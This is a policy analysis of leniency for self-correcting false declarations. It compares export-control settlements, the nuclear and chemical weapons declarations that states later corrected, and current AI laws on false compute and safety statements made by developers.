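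Nobody at Bosch seems to have hidden these sales on purpose. Bosch reported them before finishing its internal investigation, and in June prosecutors declined to charge it. It had to give up its $11.4 million profit and pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $36.2 million. Clyde & Co's *DOJ National Security Division issues first declination under new Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that about $7.8 million counted towards both sums, so Bosch owed about $39.8 million in total, roughly three and a half times its profit. A company that had planned to break the rule and then confess would have lost money. But Bosch most resembles a developer that miscounts its compute for years because nobody on its staff understands the counting rule. Such a developer has much less to fear from confessing than one that lied.

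### A confession days before the news article

The Extreme Networks case is much closer to one involving a false licence statement. The company, an American maker of networking equipment, filed false export records because its employees had deceived it.

In March 2018 Extreme's Russian subsidiary took over customer contracts from another business. One customer was MMZ Avangard, which makes missiles for Russia's S-300 and S-400 air-defence systems. American companies could not legally deal with it because the Treasury Department had blacklisted its majority owner in 2014. Extreme's compliance team reviewed the contract but missed the connection, according to National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement*.

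The Russian staff kept selling to MMZ Avangard but recorded the buyer as a company called DEMZ, so Extreme named the wrong recipient in its filings with the US government. Reuters' *How a US firm supplied networking technology* quotes DEMZ's director as saying that the company had made tools for railcar maintenance and had ceased operations in 2016.

MMZ Avangard's involvement was poorly disguised. Seven of the nine orders in the Treasury's case contained the missile maker's email addresses or its delivery address. On December 31, 2019, a sales manager in North Carolina asked the Russian distributor why DEMZ was using MMZ Avangard's web domain. The distributor replied that the domain was the customer's, and the sale went ahead.

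In November 2020 a compliance employee in Ireland followed the same domain to a missile contractor's website and asked for a signed declaration that no military buyer was involved. Within a week a letter arrived with an illegible signature. It claimed that DEMZ made components for country houses, and Extreme approved the orders.

A small group in Russia knew the truth, while colleagues in two other countries had seen enough to suspect it. A licensing body could face the same problem if a developer's engineers disguised a training run but its true size was still visible in the electricity bills. If the compliance staff had that evidence and accepted a bad explanation, the licensing body would have to decide whether the company "knew" the run's true size.

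In April 2022 an employee of Extreme Networks complained internally that the company was supplying Russian military manufacturers. Extreme later told Reuters that it had found nothing to corroborate the complaint, which it attributed to a disgruntled employee whom it had begun to dismiss for poor performance. Further allegations led it to reopen the investigation, which was still under way in October when a journalist asked for comment and supplied facts that the company's lawyers had not known. Extreme reported the sales to the Justice Department days before the article appeared. It acknowledged in a public filing that information from a news organisation had helped it uncover the sales.

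Prosecutors took four years to resolve the case. They decided that Extreme had reported the sales too late for a declination, because the press was about to expose them. However, according to National Law Review's *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, prosecutors gave significant weight to the company's earlier attempts to investigate and full credit for its cooperation, which included nearly 400,000 documents. Extreme paid a fine of $487,861 and forfeited the same amount, which was its revenue from the sales. The fine was half the statutory maximum, according to Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Announces First ‘Near Miss’ Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Its Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Extreme also had to admit to wilful export violations, filing false export information and smuggling.

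The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American sanctions, judged the same report differently. It accepted the disclosure as voluntary and halved the base penalty, although it considered the violations egregious. Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026) advises companies not to assume that different agencies will treat a disclosure the same way.

OFAC's settlement was $1,529,685, but it credited the criminal fine against that sum. Extreme therefore paid:

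$487,861 fine + $487,861 forfeiture + $1,041,824 to OFAC = about $2.02 million

Extreme's total of $2.02 million is more than four times its revenue from the sales. If Extreme had reported in time for a declination and OFAC had asked for the same settlement, it would have surrendered the $487,861 in revenue and paid OFAC the full $1,529,685, which also adds up to $2.02 million. Unless OFAC would have credited the surrendered revenue against its settlement, reporting late cost Extreme no extra money. However, because it reported late, Extreme had to admit to crimes and report to prosecutors for three years.

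Extreme may not have waited deliberately, since it was investigating before the journalist called. But a less honest company could conclude from the settlement that it can stay silent until a reporter calls and still get a discount. A licensing body could prevent this by making sure that agencies do not cancel out one another's penalties for late disclosure.

Prosecutors can still decline to charge an organisation that starts investigating only after outsiders ask questions. At the Universities Space Research Association, an American research organisation, an employee used an intermediary to hide an illegal export and then fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyer. Legal Newsline's *Justice Department skips prosecution for USRA over self-reported export violations* reports that questions from the space agency NASA led the association to investigate. The employee confessed, and the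 association reported him. According to the Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*, prosecutors declined to charge the association in April 2025 under an earlier policy, while the employee received 20 months in prison. The association seems to have benefited from acting quickly once NASA raised questions.

### Penalties relative to the value of the goods

Exyte and Applied Materials both supplied the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without the necessary licences in 2021 and 2022. The Chinese affiliate of Exyte, a German company, arranged for a local distributor to deliver flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts. When Exyte learned of the deliveries, it investigated and reported them to BIS. Exyte still had to pay $1.5 million, Mondaq reports.

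Applied Materials is an American company that makes machines for chip factories. In September 2020 BIS sent it a letter saying that it needed a licence to ship certain equipment to SMIC. The company applied for licences, but it also began shipping partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, where it finished them and sent them on to China. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company's trade specialists wrongly concluded that this work made the machines foreign products that American rules didn't cover. Senior executives supported the plan, and the day after the BIS letter a managing director told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

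The order does not mention any voluntary report of these shipments by Applied Materials. The penalty also suggests there was none, because disclosure halves the base penalty and the company paid the statutory maximum. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed grand jury subpoenas. That disclosure reported an investigation already under way and did not admit a violation.

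| Company | Reported itself | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 |
| Bosch | Yes | About $72 million | $36.2 million | 0.50 |
| Applied Materials | No sign of it | $126.25 million | $252.5 million | 2.00 |

BIS's formula cuts the penalty by only half for disclosure, so the rest of the roughly three-quarters difference between the two cases probably reflects how serious the agency considered each one. If Applied Materials had reported itself and BIS had still called the case egregious, the maximum penalty would have been about $126 million, the value of the goods. BIS had warned Applied Materials directly, and the company set up a new production route for the customer named in the warning, while Exyte's affiliate had a distributor deliver fairly basic parts.

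Other cases make the pattern less clear. Supply Chain Dive reports that GlobalFoundries, another American chip company, paid $500,000 in 2024 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to an SMIC affiliate, or about 3 percent of their value. If GlobalFoundries reported itself, companies that do so can pay from 3 to 53 percent of the value. If it did not, it paid far less than two companies that did.

Raw settlement totals are an even less reliable guide to the effect of disclosure. OFAC settled with the toolmaker Haas Automation for $1.04 million over an egregious Russia-related case that Haas had not disclosed. Extreme's settlement with OFAC was almost 50 percent larger, even though Extreme had disclosed its case.

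Published settlements are also an unrepresentative sample of cases. In fiscal 2025 BIS sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions. A comparison of penalties leaves out companies that confessed and got only a warning letter, as well as companies that stayed silent and were never caught, so it makes both confession and silence look more expensive than they are. To measure the discount, researchers would need many cases of similar seriousness, including those that ended without a penalty.

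The effect of confessing on criminal charges is no clearer. Prosecutors declined to charge Bosch after it confessed, but they also closed their investigation of Applied Materials without action. Bosch might have escaped charges anyway, since its violations were not wilful.

Even if the ratios were typical, confessing would not be cheaper for every company. A company that expected to pay half the value if it confessed and twice the value if caught would save money by confessing only if its chance of being caught were above 25 percent.

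### Larger penalties

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. According to Mondaq, administrative penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million.

A few large cases can produce such a jump. The software company Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. Without that case, the total would have been about $13 million, not much more than the year before. The Applied Materials penalty in 2026 was more than twice the 2025 total. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, the government has cut back on training and outreach for exporters, and pending bills could raise fines further.

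Larger penalties may not bring many more confessions, because BIS discounts the penalty by a percentage. Doubling the penalty therefore doubles both the amount owed after confessing and the expected penalty for staying silent. Larger penalties do make the fixed costs of confessing, such as legal fees, matter less, and they would do more to encourage confessions under a programme that waives the penalty altogether.

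### Whether companies can trust the offer

A promise of leniency is useful only if companies believe it. A Mondaq commentary on the March 2026 policy argues that the Justice Department has made itself harder to trust by investigating the president's political opponents and seeming to favour companies aligned with the administration. Three days after the department announced the policy, a federal judge quashed its investigation of Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, writing that the government had offered no evidence of a crime.

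The department says the policy is meant to make its decisions more uniform, predictable and fair. John Eisenberg, who heads its National Security Division, said the Bosch decision reflected "clear benefits" for companies that disclose promptly. Neither statement rebuts the charge of favouritism, because the department could treat Bosch fairly and still punish a company the president disliked.

There is little sign so far that corporate enforcement has collapsed or changed drastically. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 public resolutions in 2025, about as many as in earlier years, although companies paid less in total. But investigations take years, so many of these cases began under previous officials.

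Prosecutors can also depart from their published terms for nonpolitical reasons. Under the policy, near-miss agreements are supposed to last less than three years, but Extreme's runs for three, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The difference is small, and the agreement can end early, but this was the department's first use of the near-miss terms.

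Distrust of the authority discourages confession most where violations are hardest to find. Suppose a company faces a penalty of 100, and the authority promises to waive it all if the company confesses. If the authority breaks its promise, the company pays the full 100, because its confession proves the violation. With a 60 percent chance of being caught anyway, the company should confess if it thinks the authority is more than 40 percent likely to keep its promise. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, it needs to be more than 95 percent sure.

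Favouritism can also discourage self-disclosure, because a company that expects friends in government to protect it has little reason to confess.

Developers might trust an international AI body less than they trust a national prosecutor, because the body's member governments would have their own AI companies to protect. A developer from a country on bad terms with the body's most powerful members might fear that those members would use its confession against it or pass details of its model to a rival. Penalties fixed in advance, like the British tax percentages, would leave less room for favouritism. They would not protect the developer's secrets, so the body would also need strict limits on who could read a confession.

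## States that corrected false nuclear and chemical declarations

An international AI body would probably receive many declarations from governments, or from developers through their governments. A false compute figure could come from a developer that deceived its own government or from a government hiding a project.

Arms control offers the closest precedent. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to verify the declarations. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention make similar declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct (the items it lists are as described) and complete (it leaves nothing out). Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors have to look for undeclared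 items.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and submitted its first inventory that October. The inventory included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. The government did not disclose that it had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had just taken them apart.

In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), a team of senior inspectors reported "no evidence" that the country's inventory was incomplete. The team had visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and seen a corrugated metal building that the air force supposedly used as a store and workshop. Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that the country had put up a corrugated iron shed there in 1987, over one of two shafts meant for an underground nuclear test. The building the inspectors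 visited was very probably this shed.

President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's weapons programme on 24 March 1993. Outside observers had already guessed where the uranium came from (Kelley 2023, *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*), but nobody seems to have been close to proving it. Stumpf argued that the country had no duty to disclose a programme it had ended before joining the treaty. On that view, the 1991 inventory was accurate, and the government had left out only the history behind it.

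The inspectors' main test of completeness was a material balance. Enrichment separates uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a waste with less, but the total amount of uranium-235 stays the same. For example, 500 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 3,550 kg of uranium-235. If a plant that processed this much recorded 2,000 kg in the product and 1,450 kg in the waste, 100 kg would be unaccounted for, more than enough for a bomb. The same gap would appear with no uranium missing if the plant had measured the uranium-235 in its waste about 7 percent too low.

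The managers of South Africa's pilot enrichment plant put little value on its waste and measured it poorly. The 1992 inspection team found an apparent discrepancy in the plant's uranium balance. After South Africa's disclosure, inspectors went through many thousands of operating records and estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the discrepancy shrank to a level that ordinary measurement error could explain, and the estimate matched the declared amount.

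Inspectors were able to check South Africa's account partly by luck. The rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Officials had destroyed most records of the weapons themselves, finishing the day before de Klerk's speech, so inspectors had to compare identification numbers on surviving parts with the remaining log books.

Destroying bomb designs also keeps them from spreading, and the inspectors recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and parts. But Kelley, who took part as the IAEA's weapons engineer, says the first lesson of such inspections is to analyse evidence before anyone destroys it. An AI body that ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model would face the same conflict between preventing its spread and preserving evidence.

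Kelley concludes that South Africa's account of its weapons was true as far as anyone could determine. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

An AI body could try a similar balance for compute. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the rate assumed earlier, a data centre with 50,000 chips can perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors could subtract the declared runs and other recorded work and ask about the rest. But a 20 percent uncertainty in the chips' working rate would amount to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to hide a run at the 10²⁶ FLOP licensing threshold.

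### Iraq's chicken farm

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq had to submit what the UN called full, final and complete disclosures, and by August 1995 it had submitted three on biological weapons alone.

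On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq then withdrew its third biological disclosure and admitted a far larger programme that included putting biological agents into weapons. On 20 August Iraqi officials took inspectors to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel's family. The IAEA describes more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents there, covering every category of weapon.

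Iraqi officials said Kamel had hidden the papers from the government. But The Independent reported that inspectors noticed the papers looked surprisingly clean for documents kept on a chicken farm. Iraq had recently blamed gaps in its nuclear records on disruption from its invasion of Kuwait, and it now handed over hundreds of thousands of pages.

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows that its chairman first interviewed Kamel on 22 August, so Iraq had started confessing before the inspectors heard what he knew. Extreme Networks similarly reported its Russian sales days before an article appeared.

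Even so, UNSCOM said in its December 1995 report to the United Nations that the documents had greatly sped up its work by allowing it to check some of Iraq's claims and identify others that needed investigation. The documents also led to further admissions about the nerve agent VX and nuclear weapons.

Iraq said it had already destroyed everything it had just revealed, on oral orders and without keeping records. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq is Still a Threat, U.N. Says* quotes an inspector as saying, "We have to assume the worst." In October 1995 the inspectors still did not believe Iraq had given a full account. UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, was still working through unresolved questions after Iraq submitted another declaration in late 2002.

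By then Iraq had little left to disclose, at least about nuclear weapons. Kelley writes that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government that has issued several "final" disclosures may not be believed when it issues a true one, especially if it has destroyed the supporting evidence.

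### South Korea's laboratory experiments

South Korea's 2004 correction is probably the closest to an AI licensing case, because the government said scientists at a national research institute had acted without its knowledge. The account below follows the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) unless otherwise noted.

In 1982 scientists in Seoul dissolved a small assembly of irradiated uranium to study how to separate the plutonium. South Korea listed the assembly as still inside the reactor, and the following year reported it as discarded and never irradiated. In 2000 other scientists used lasers to enrich uranium. They produced only 200 milligrams, but some of it reached 77 percent uranium-235, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past* describes as theoretically sufficient for a weapon.

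The admissions came in stages:

| Date | What the IAEA did or found | South Korea's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | Found two particles containing plutonium in samples from Seoul | – |
| December 1999 | Asked about the particles | Did not admit separating plutonium |
| December 2002 and April 2003 | Asked to visit the laser centre | Refused twice |
| December 2003 | Asked again about plutonium, after new samples confirmed the first | Admitted the 1982 experiment in March 2004 |
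| March 2004 | Visited the laser centre | Barred sampling and denied using nuclear material |
| August 2004 | Received South Korea's first declaration under new rules | Disclosed the laser enrichment |
| Autumn 2004 | Inspected sites and asked about published information | Disclosed more uranium processing and another enrichment experiment |

The new rules were the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access and requires states to declare more. It took effect in South Korea in February 2004. Without it, the government might have kept refusing visits. Officials said they had learned of the laser experiments only in June. A diplomat who spoke to the Arms Control Association thought that higher-level officials had probably known, because the work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and South Korea had tried to deceive inspectors before.

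A false declaration could originate with either the developer or its government. If a developer lies to its government, which passes the figure on in good faith, an AI body would want the developer to confess to the government and the government to report the confession. Either could prevent the correction by staying silent. A government that lied would also have a reason to blame the developer.

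Inspectors tested South Korea's account in several ways. Chemical analysis showed that the plutonium experiment could not have taken place after 1982. A computer model of the laser equipment predicted enrichment close to the declared level. But in 1994 the country had dismantled three laboratories for making uranium metal, so the IAEA could not confirm how much they had produced. And uranium that supposedly came from a local coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally.

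The plutonium particles revealed the experiment fifteen years later. A concealed AI training run leaves no comparable residue in the building. Its traces are mostly records, such as power bills, chip purchases and server logs, and the people who hid the run may be able to alter or delete some of them.

The IAEA eventually resolved its concerns about South Korea. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved* reports that in June 2008 the agency found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country.

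### New governments in Libya and Syria

Libya agreed in late 2003 to give up a secret nuclear programme. Kelley attributes the decision to the invasion of Iraq and the programme's failures. Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology, but the disclosure surprised them because Libya also had drawings and instructions for a bomb.

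The IAEA used its own centrifuge experts to check Libya's enrichment work. Two inspectors with security clearance from nuclear-armed states read the bomb design documents, then searched for equipment that could have built the device. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* reports that the checks confirmed Libya had secretly pursued uranium conversion and enrichment for many years.

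Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention soon afterwards and declared a stock of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared chemical weapons that his government had hidden from inspectors, including filled artillery shells.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international mission supervised the destruction of the declared stockpile and finished in August 2014.

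Inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and Syria repeatedly amended it without closing them. Government forces also kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2023 the OPCW still could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors let inspectors in. The OPCW had information about more than 100 sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that by early 2026 OPCW teams had visited 23 sites and found at least two that Syria might have had to declare. If all 23 were among the suspected sites and the rest were similar, Syria might have had to declare about 9% of them. The true share could be much higher, because some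 high-priority sites were still too dangerous to visit.

In May 2026 the search uncovered dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus's Role in Eliminating the Legacy of Assad's Programme* (2026) reports that in early November a team identified more equipment, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. In late November Syria asked for a timetable to finish inspections and end the special measures against it, but the full extent of Assad's programme was still unclear.

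In both countries, a successor to the government that had lied made the later corrections. It had no guilt of its own to hide and strong reasons to expose its predecessor. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a new owner or board, which might be more willing to disclose a concealed run than the people who ordered it. But a willing successor may not know the whole truth. Syria's new leaders have struggled with missing records, some of which Assad's government destroyed.

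### What states got for correcting the record

British taxpayers can look up how much admitting a false statement will reduce their penalty, but neither the IAEA nor the OPCW publishes a scale of reductions for states that correct their declarations. The members make a political decision about how to treat each state, which takes the place of a leniency programme.

| State | Treatment after the correction |
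|---|---|
| South Africa | Kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection |
| Iraq | Remained under UN sanctions and intrusive inspections |
| South Korea | Received a statement of "serious concern" but no referral to the Security Council |
| Libya | Gave up its nuclear material; the United States lifted most of its sanctions |
| Syria, after Assad | Regained the voting rights that it had lost in 2021 |

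How much a state was trusted seems to have mattered as much as what it had done. Kelley contrasts South Africa, which had built bombs and could keep its uranium, with Libya, which had built none but had to give up even a storage cylinder of uranium gas. Other governments demanded this of Libya, though IAEA rules did not require it.

The treatment of South Korea was the most disputed. The IAEA is supposed to report a finding of noncompliance to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In November 2004 the agency's board called South Korea's failure to report its experiments a serious concern, but did not use the word "noncompliance" in its published conclusion (IAEA, 2004). The board welcomed the country's cooperation and noted that the quantities were small and the experiments had apparently stopped.

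Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that Iran was treated much more harshly than South Korea for similar failures, which the IAEA described in a report the same week. South Korea had used 3.5 kg of uranium metal in its unreported enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8 kg. The comparison is selective, since Iran had also been building a large enrichment plant, and South Korea's few hundred milligrams of enriched uranium were far too little for a bomb. But South Korea had denied the experiments and refused visits before it confessed, which would probably have counted against it under a published tariff. As a US ally, it could also reasonably expect more sympathy from the board than Iran could.

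Syria's reward was more explicit. The OPCW restored its voting rights in July 2026 in return for "constructive engagement" and a willingness to destroy the hidden weapons, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The day before, the United States had announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Removal from the list may well have been worth more than the voting rights to a government trying to rebuild its foreign relations.

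A board with political discretion can offer rewards that no fixed schedule could include, and it can distinguish a laboratory experiment from a weapons programme. But a state considering a confession cannot know how the board will treat it, and one without powerful allies has good reason to expect harsh treatment. Inspectors are also reluctant to provoke a crisis. Kelley writes that the IAEA has in practice forfeited its right to demand special inspections by hardly ever using it, and it asks for voluntary visits instead. South Korea refused two such requests without immediate penalty. An AI body that depended on the goodwill of its most powerful members could end up with similarly weak powers, whatever its founding treaty allowed.

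### Confessing to part of the truth

A state with several secrets can admit the ones inspectors are likely to find and hide the rest. In the clearest example, Assad gave up a Syrian chemical stockpile in 2013 that the outside world already knew about, which helped to avert American air strikes. The destruction mission ended once the declared chemicals were gone, and the sites he had left out of his declaration stayed hidden for more than a decade.

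A partial confession can help a state hide what it has not declared. It makes the state look cooperative, so other governments are less willing to confront it over the remaining doubts. It also occupies inspectors, because counting and destroying 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals takes people who could otherwise have searched for undeclared ones.

Kaplow and Shavell's advice to keep inspecting firms that have admitted something minor applies to states too. South Korea's declaration of August 2004 was also incomplete, but the IAEA sent a team within days and returned twice before the board met. Those inspections revealed some of the uranium processing that the declaration had left out, which the agency might never have learned about if it had accepted the declaration without inspecting.

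Inspectors cannot keep searching at full strength forever, and if no disclosure ever satisfies them, a state gains little by making a complete one. Iraq's experience after 1995 points to this danger, while Syria's after 2014 points to the opposite danger of accepting an incomplete disclosure. The South African and South Korean cases differed more because of the evidence available than because of the inspectors' patience. Both countries gave inspectors enough access and surviving material to test their accounts independently.

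### What five cases cannot settle

These five cases are well known because the truth came out, at least in part. They don't include states that lied successfully or states that were caught and refused to confess. For example, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, and as of 2004 it had not been able to verify anything there since December 2002. Including such cases would make correction look much less common.

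The five cases also cannot isolate the effect of leniency. Iraq and Libya faced war or the threat of it, South Korea had new reporting duties, and Syria's fullest correction followed a revolution. South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons and wanted to end its isolation. Any of these governments might have corrected its declaration without expecting leniency, and nobody can say how many others kept quiet because they had not been promised it. It is equally hard to tell whether the decision not to refer South Korea to the Security Council encouraged another state to conceal its work.

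## AI laws on false statements and the disclosures AI companies made in 2026

Arms-control treaties require states to declare what they have. Existing AI laws require much less of developers, and none of the laws below requires a developer to get approval before training a model. A developer can still break these laws by making a false statement, but hardly any of them specify what happens if the developer corrects it.

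### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers declare their training runs. A developer that wants to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must also record how much compute it used and supply the figure on request. Models above that level have to meet the Act's safety requirements unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). A developer therefore has a reason to understate its compute, like the hypothetical developer that wanted to avoid inspectors.

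Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because negligence is enough, a careless miscount could lead to a fine. The limit is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies to developers that fail to notify at all.

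The article requires the Commission to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. An early correction could help a company by shortening the infringement, but the article doesn't mention self-reporting. By contrast, when national authorities fine companies over particular AI systems, such as a tool that screens job applicants, Article 99 of the Act requires them to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. EU legislators evidently thought self-reporting should count there, but they left it out of the rules for the most powerful models.

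The Commission could fill this gap by publishing its own reductions in fines, as it did for cartels. Its power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice so far.

Mistakes in incident reports are easier to correct. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, a developer must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer can use these updates to correct an early mistake without formally confessing to it. The same approach would suit compute figures, which engineers may also need several attempts to get right.

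### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It bans them from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

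A false compute figure might not break this law unless it misled somebody about catastrophic risk. The penalties are also small. Under the clause that Kodama and Chen quote, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The clause doesn't mention smaller developers.

SB 53 does not guarantee leniency to a developer that corrects a false statement. A court could treat a corrected statement as a less severe violation, but the developer can't count on that when it decides whether to come forward.

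The law's whistleblower protections may do more to expose false statements. A company may not retaliate against a California employee who reports a suspected violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give staff who work on risk an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on the company's response. The law offers no reward for reporting, but an engineer who knows about a false statement has less to lose by reporting it, so the statement should be more likely to be detected.

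New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen call it quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It too seems to offer no leniency for correcting a false statement, and the higher maximum for repeat violations may discourage corrections, because a developer that admits to a first violation risks a larger penalty the next time. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

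### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill would override much of this state legislation. It would also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department.

The statement covers only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts. It doesn't cover planned compute or earlier runs, so the hypothetical developer would have nowhere on the form to tell its two lies. The bill also gives the department no power to reject the statement because a run looks dangerous, which makes the requirement less like a licence than it sounds. The bill does settle one question that causes honest miscounts, by adding the compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial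 modifications to that of the original run.

A developer that puts false information in the disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day, with no exception for honest mistakes. The bill also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. In that report, the developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" the required subjects. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, but the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

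The bill doesn't clearly require a developer to correct an honest report if it later discovers that part of the report was wrong. US exporters, by contrast, have a duty to keep their statements up to date.

The bill would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier and tell the government how they were responding to its findings. If the verifier later determined that part of a developer's response was inaccurate or misleading, it would have seven days to notify the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. This would give the developer a reason to check its own claims first, but the bill doesn't reduce penalties for developers that correct an error before the verifier finds it.

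Daily penalties do reward speed, because a correction stops the count. They are much less use once time has passed. Suppose false information has been on file for 240 days, and the developer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught a year from now. Correcting it today would cost

240 × $10,000 = $2.4 million

while the expected cost of waiting is

0.20 × 605 × $10,000 = $1.21 million

On these odds, confessing is cheaper than staying silent only for about the first 91 days. After that, the developer already owes so much for its past silence that risking detection is cheaper. The daily rate doesn't affect this result because it multiplies both the cost of confessing and the expected cost of staying silent. Capping the number of days charged to a developer that came forward unprompted would help preserve the incentive to confess.

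Under the bill, prosecutors "may" bring an action, so they could choose not to sue a developer that had corrected its statement. The developer would depend on their discretion, much as American cartel members did before 1993.

The bill's section on emergencies includes an "opportunity to cure". Before the Commerce Secretary suspends a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer normally gets a chance to remove the danger. This opportunity doesn't cover false statements. The bill also lets developers amend their incident reports, but it doesn't specify whether an amendment counts in their favour.

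The bill is not law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her version would expand incident reporting. Democrats take control of the House in January, so the bill could still change substantially, and a clause on voluntary corrections would be easy to add.

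### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is more lenient than any of these, but it covers certain harmful uses of AI rather than false statements. It prohibits, for example, systems built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Before suing, the state's attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to cure the violation. The attorney general cannot sue if the company does so and explains in writing what it has changed.

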